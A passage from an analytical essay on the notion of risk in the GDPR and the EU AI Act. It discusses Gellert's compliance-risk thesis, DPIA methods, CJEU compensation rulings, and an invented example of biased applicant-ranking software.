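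P(harm) = P(harm and breach) + P(harm and no breach).

Compliance risk covers only the first term, which shrinks as a controller improves its compliance. For a well-run organisation, most of the remaining harm may therefore be in the term that compliance risk does not cover.

Gellert has a fairly good reply, which is that compliance covers more than it seems to. The GDPR requires processing to be fair as well as lawful, and a DPIA has to examine whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. If people lose their homes over five-euro debts listed in the register, the register is probably not compliant after all. Article 36 supports this reply by allowing the supervisory authority to step in when the planned processing would infringe the GDPR, "in particular" where the controller has "insufficiently identified or mitigated the risk". Leaving people exposed to a high risk can therefore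 be an infringement in itself.

But this reply brings back the circularity that Articles 24 and 32 created. To judge whether the register is proportionate, the controller first has to estimate how many people will lose a home and how badly that will affect them. Likewise, it can't know whether it has mitigated a risk sufficiently until it knows what the risk is. The judgement about compliance depends on a prior estimate of harm, which reverses the order in Gellert's account.

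Gellert could also argue that harm from normal operation belongs elsewhere in the DPIA. The EDPB's template puts it under necessity and proportionality, and keeps the risk section for accidents and abuse. The controller would still consider the harm to people refused a flat, but would not call it a risk. This argument works if controllers take the necessity test seriously. It also means that compliance risk describes only one part of the assessment, and that a controller who did only that part would miss the main effect of its register.

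The law deliberately allows some harm to remain. Under Recital 4, the right to data protection isn't absolute and must be balanced against other rights, and landlords have a legitimate interest in knowing whether a tenant pays. Even so, the register could let people add a note about a disputed debt, or remove a debt as soon as they pay it. An assessor who counts refusals as harm, and not only breaches, has a reason to look for such measures even after lawyers have judged the register compliant.

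Lawful processing can also hurt people who aren't in the data. A city might plan its bus routes from the phone records of residents who agreed to share them, and close a stop used mostly by old people without mobile phones. Yeung and Bygrave would have the city consider those people, because Article 35(1) refers to the rights of "natural persons". Gellert's formula mentions only data subjects, as does Article 35(7). Kloza and colleagues call the GDPR's terminology on this point inconsistent.

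### Compensation after the event

The law treats harm differently once it has happened. Article 82 gives a right to compensation to anyone who has suffered material or non-material damage as a result of an infringement. In 2023, the CJEU held in *Österreichische Post* (C-300/21) that a claimant needs an infringement, actual damage and a causal link between them.

The CJEU's recent judgment in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026) shows how the conditions work. A man living in Austria subscribed to a German optician's newsletter, asked for access to his data 13 days later, and claimed at least €1,000 when the optician refused. The optician said the man did this to companies systematically. The Court held that a person can be compensated for a refusal of access even though the harm doesn't come from processing data. But the man would have to prove that he had actually suffered damage,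 and he couldn't recover if the determining cause was his own decision to hand over his data to create a claim.

Damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, and loss of control over one's data can count even if nobody misuses the data. In a case about a bank that disclosed a job applicant's failed salary negotiations, the Court accepted that proven worry or anger can also be damage, according to heise online's *Job application data breach*. It also held that the seriousness of the bank's fault can't affect the amount of compensation. A fear of misuse has to be well founded, not merely alleged, and the consequences have to be distinct from the infringement itself.

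The Court therefore treats the first and third columns of the table as separate. This distinction supports reading Gellert's formula as only a tendency, since a court can't presume damage from low compliance, but it isn't evidence that risk means risk of damage. Kloza and colleagues stress that a risk concerns what may happen, and that a risk to a right can exist without any damage. The neighbour whose file the clerk read would have no claim for distress she never felt, but the hospital should still have identified the danger of staff reading files out of curiosity.

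Hindsight also matters less in judging a DPIA than in deciding a claim for compensation, which starts from what happened. Kloza and colleagues regard identifying risks as a duty of reasonable effort, so a controller isn't liable merely because its DPIA failed to foresee something. *Risk and fundamental rights infringements as a form of 'damage'* (2025) proposes bringing assessment and compensation closer together by using fundamental rights norms and risk evaluation techniques to decide what counts as damage under Article 82. A court might then ask much the same questions about severity that the controller should have asked beforehand.

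Even under that proposal, neither the driver nor the people refused a flat could claim compensation under Article 82 if the processing was lawful. In some cases they could object to the processing on grounds relating to their particular situation, but only after it had begun to affect them. A DPIA takes place earlier, when the controller can still change its plans, but an assessment limited to compliance risk would give the controller no reason to change them for the sake of the people affected.

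## What the argument means for assessing algorithmic systems

Gellert ends the abstract of *Understanding the notion of risk in the General Data Protection Regulation* by warning that how the GDPR defines risk is "somewhat irrelevant", because the assessor's method and the type of risk it deals with matter more. This is probably his most useful point for anyone who has to assess an algorithm. The abstract doesn't mention algorithms, so applying his argument to them goes beyond what he says there.

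### The method and the type of risk

Gellert also takes up an older debate about how a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) differs from a privacy impact assessment (PIA). Organisations carried out PIAs long before the GDPR, usually voluntarily, and a PIA can cover effects on privacy that no law addresses. For example, a shop that plans to track customers' phones around the building might learn from a PIA that customers would find this creepy. The GDPR, by contrast, requires a DPIA for high-risk processing.

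Gellert regards compliance and risk as deeply interconnected, so he can't say, as those who separate them can, that a PIA examines risks while a DPIA checks the law. His thesis suggests instead that the two assessments measure a project against different standards, though the abstract doesn't say this explicitly. The shop's PIA can use any reasonable idea of privacy, but its DPIA uses the GDPR's. The customers' unease would then matter in the DPIA mainly as a sign of a possible breach, such as a failure to tell them about the tracking.

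The warning seems to contradict the comparison of operations A and B, where the choice of event reversed the order of the risks. The warning makes more sense if "definition" means the words of the law and "type of risk" means the event that an assessor writes on the form. For example, a company can quote Recital 75 in its DPIA and then fill in a spreadsheet that covers only hacking.

An assessment depends heavily on its form, as the method of the French data protection authority, the CNIL, shows. The assessor starts from a feared event, such as illegitimate access to data, unwanted changes to them or their disappearance. They describe how the event could affect people and rate its severity on four levels, from negligible to maximum. They then list the threats that could cause the event, rate its likelihood, also on four levels, choose protective measures and rate the risk again.

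For an employer that stores job applications, the feared event is that an outsider reads them, and the threat is a recruiter's stolen password. The severity is high because an applicant's current boss might find out and dismiss the applicant. A second login step makes the event less likely but doesn't change its severity.

This works well for security. But if the employer's software ranks women below equally good men, nobody has gained illegitimate access to anything, and the data are all still there. The risk table has no row for the problem. In a separate part of the CNIL's method, the controller explains how it respects each legal principle, so an attentive assessor could still raise the problem there. But that part doesn't rate severity or likelihood, and someone who reads only the risk scores would see the risk of a stolen password and nothing about the ranking.

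The EDPB's 2026 template has a separate table for the effects of normal operation. Controllers have to explain how each threat could materialise, where it comes from (one suggested source is "wrong design") and how it would affect people's rights. The biased ranking clearly belongs in that table. A controller would find the problem whether or not it adopted Gellert's definition of risk, which is a good argument for his warning.

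### A system that ranks job applicants

In an invented example, a company receives 1,000 applications for ten jobs. It buys software that learned from the company's past hiring decisions, scores every applicant, and invites the 100 with the highest scores to an interview. Two hundred of the applicants, most of them women, have taken a career break of more than a year. The software invites 4 of them (2%) and 96 of the other 800 (12%). The two groups are equally well qualified, so a fair ranking would invite about 20 people who have had a break.

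The company will probably need a DPIA, because the ranking arguably meets four of the reasons the template lists for conducting one: scoring people's performance at work, automated decisions with significant effects, new technology, and data about people who can't easily refuse because the controller has more power than they do.

An assessor who follows Gellert would go through the GDPR's requirements and estimate how likely the company is to breach each one. The first requirement is a lawful basis. Consent is a weak choice because applicants may fear that refusing would lose them the job. The company would probably rely instead on its legitimate interest in efficient hiring. It would then have to show that it needs the ranking for this purpose and that the applicants' interests don't override its own. The risk is that a court would disagree, for example because two recruiters could have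 read the applications in a week.

For data minimisation, the template requires the controller to justify every item of data. The software might use postcodes because employees who live nearby stay longer. Postcodes are then statistically relevant, but they can also be proxies for ethnic origin or income. The justification is much harder to write for a model with hundreds of such inputs, and the company may not know which of them affected the score.

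Under Recital 71, in the collection by Efroni and colleagues, controllers that profile people should use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures and minimise the risk of errors. The accuracy of a score is harder to assess than that of a fact such as the date of a degree, because a score is a prediction about how someone would perform in a job. The company can check the predictions for the ten people it hires, but it never learns how the other 990 would have done, so it can't count the good applicants whom the software wrongly rejected.

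The career breaks fall under the GDPR's fairness principle. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *GDPR and the AI Act interplay*, courts and data protection authorities already use that principle against discrimination in automated decisions. This matters because the event Gellert counts is a breach of the GDPR, while the ban on sex discrimination in hiring comes from other laws. If fairness meant little more than openness with applicants, the company could discriminate without breaching the GDPR, and the assessment would miss it.

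Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions such as decisions necessary for a contract. In its 2023 *SCHUFA Holding* judgment (C-634/21), on credit scoring, the CJEU held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives it draws strongly on it. Article 22 may therefore still apply when a recruiter approves the list of 100. The assessor can check how often recruiters change the list, as well as reading the company's policy. If recruiters have changed two names in the last 5,000, their approval is a formality, and a breach is likely.

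An assessor who instead looked for probable damage would start from the applicants' losses. The group gets 16 fewer interviews because of the penalty for career breaks. One interview in ten leads to a job, so the group can expect 1.6 fewer jobs. If a job pays €40,000 a year, the expected loss in the first year is €64,000, or €320 for each of the 200 applicants. Most of them would not have got the job anyway and will never know about the penalty, so they would have trouble proving any damage.

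The total is even more misleading. The company hires ten people whether or not the software penalises career breaks, so the total wages lost across all 1,000 applicants stay the same, because one group gains what the other loses. An assessor who counted only this total would conclude that the discrimination does no harm. Compliance risk is clearly better here, at least on the broad reading of fairness, because the assessor must ask whether the company may treat people this way before asking how much they lost.

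But suppose the company removes the penalty, drops the postcodes and gives its recruiters time to review the list properly, and its lawyers are satisfied. If thirty other employers in the region use the same software, they will all reject an applicant whom it scores badly. Each employer has complied with the law, and each DPIA shows a low compliance risk, but the applicant has been out of work for a year. An assessment of probable damage could detect this harm if the assessor looked beyond a single employer.

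It would also suggest a remedy. The company could give ten of its interviews to applicants chosen at random from outside the top 100. Applicants whom the software undervalues would then have a chance of an interview, and the company would start to learn how often the scores are wrong. The random interviews would also improve its evidence on accuracy, so they would serve both assessments.

In *GDPR and the Concept of Risk*, Demetzou argued that features of new technologies, such as complexity, autonomous behaviour and the generation of large amounts of personal data, influence how we should understand risk. The ranking system has all of these to some degree. Because it is complex, the company may see that career breaks lower the score but be unable to find out why, in which case a lawyer can't judge whether the rule behind it is fair. If the supplier retrains the model every month, the software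 the company assessed in January may differ from the software it uses in June. The scores are also new personal data, which a recruiter could reuse years later. These features make both kinds of estimate less reliable.

### Risk in the AI Act

Gellert (2021), in *The role of the risk-based approach in the General data protection Regulation*, considered the approach in the GDPR together with the European Commission's newly proposed AI Act, and asked in his subtitle whether the new law is "Business as usual?" Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, cite his 2021 work for the observation that the AI Act uses risk to define which rules apply. They also cite it, alongside Yeung and Bygrave, and Malgieri and Santos, for the argument that measuring the value of a fundamental right may be a contradiction in terms.

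One clear difference between the AI Act and the GDPR is who decides how risky a system is. Under the GDPR, the controller assesses the risk of its own processing, whereas the AI Act itself sorts systems into risk levels. It prohibits some, imposes requirements on "high-risk" ones and leaves most of the rest alone. Dunn and De Gregorio, writing when the AI Act was still a proposal, described the GDPR's approach as bottom-up and the AI Act's as top-down. The AI Act lists recruitment software as high-risk. Providers can generally take a listed system out of that category by showing that it poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people, as the applicant ranking does.

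The AI Act also defines risk, which the GDPR does not. Under Article 3(2), risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. This wording is hard to reconcile with Gellert's reading, because the event in question is a harm and not a breach. Article 9 departs further from his reading by requiring the provider, the company that develops the system, to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those that arise when customers use the system as intended. The applicant rejected by thirty law-abiding employers therefore falls within the subject matter of Article 9, but was outside the scope of compliance risk.

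Gasiola and colleagues point out that the definition's terms "probability", "severity" and even "combination" are open to interpretation, and that neither the Commission's original impact assessment nor its recent guidelines contain a specific method of calculation. A probability has to refer to an event, and they use a weather forecast to show that even a 40% chance of rain is ambiguous. The provider of the ranking software can similarly choose which event to report. It could say that for every 1,000 applicants, 1.6 miss out on a job because of the penalty for career breaks, or that people with career breaks are almost certain to have one-sixth of the others' chance of an interview. Both statements are true, but the first will make the risk look much smaller in the provider's documentation.

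Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of manoeuvre "risk hacking". They warn that letting providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system, such as the employer) choose how to quantify risk could lead to lower classifications and regulatory shortcuts. This is much the same concern about method that Gellert raised eight years earlier, even though the law now defines risk.

They propose considering severity first, so that a grave harm isn't overlooked because its probability is low. They also read the AI Act's classification as weighing a system's possible harm against its purpose. For instance, the Act prohibits systems that infer emotions in the workplace but allows them for medical or security reasons. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party had wanted to keep the controller's own interest out of the risk estimate. Weighing harm against purpose is less worrying when the legislature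 does it in advance for everyone than when an employer does it for itself, but Article 9 of the Act leaves the provider to judge what remaining risk is acceptable.

### Which assessments apply, and when

The AI Act divides the work between the provider, which knows how the software works but doesn't know the company's applicants, and the company, which knows the applicants but can't inspect the software. Article 27 requires public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. A city council that ranked applicants with the software would have to carry out this assessment. An ordinary private company would not, so the DPIA remains its main occasion to consider the people it rejects.

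According to *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), the approach behind these duties came mainly from industrial safety, although data protection law has followed a similar procedure since its early generations. Where both assessments apply, Article 27 lets the fundamental rights assessment complement the DPIA, so the council doesn't have to repeat what it has already covered. Gruchała, Nicosia and Zięciak (2025), three consultants, examine how the two fit with the conformity assessment, which checks a product against the AI Act's requirements. Harmonising all three should save work, but a single form that offered only one kind of event for all three purposes could repeat the weakness of the CNIL's risk table on a larger scale. A sensible combined form would list breaches and harm from lawful use in separate rows and not add their scores together.

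These duties don't yet apply to the ranking software. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), amended the AI Act in July 2026. The rules for listed high-risk systems, including employment screening, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL sets out. Until then the company has to rely on the GDPR and equality law.

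The same amendments extend the legal basis for using personal data to detect certain biases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). To find out whether the ranking disadvantages an ethnic minority, somebody has to know which applicants belong to it, and ethnic origin is sensitive data. An assessor concerned only with data minimisation would tell the company not to collect it. That would lower the company's risk of breaching the minimisation principle but raise its risk of breaching the fairness principle without noticing.

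The GDPR may also change through the separate Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025. Under the proposal, the EDPB would draw up a common methodology for DPIAs, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The EDPB welcomed the idea in a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor. If Gellert is right about method, this change is more important than it sounds, because the methodology could determine which events every controller in the EU has to consider.

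The Commission also proposed to relax Article 22 so that a company could make a fully automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could make it instead. At present, a strong argument against the ranking is that recruiters could read the applications themselves, and the change would weaken that argument. The company's compliance risk would fall as soon as the law took effect, although the software would still reject the same people. Gellert's measure depends on the level of protection the law provides, so it can't show that this level has dropped.

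This change may never happen. The digital rights group EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to remove the changes to Article 22's structure. Members of the European Parliament have also proposed over 1,000 amendments to the bill's privacy provisions, and the privacy group noyb analysed these amendments in *Ranking* (2026).

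In mid-November the changes were still only planned. The news site netzpolitik.org reported on a European Trade Union Institute study on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*. According to the study, the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights. Uber drivers have defended their rights at work by requesting access to their data, and the site warns that misuse of data in the workplace could become harder to uncover. An applicant with a career break needs similar information, because a single rejection letter looks the same whether or not the software penalised the break.
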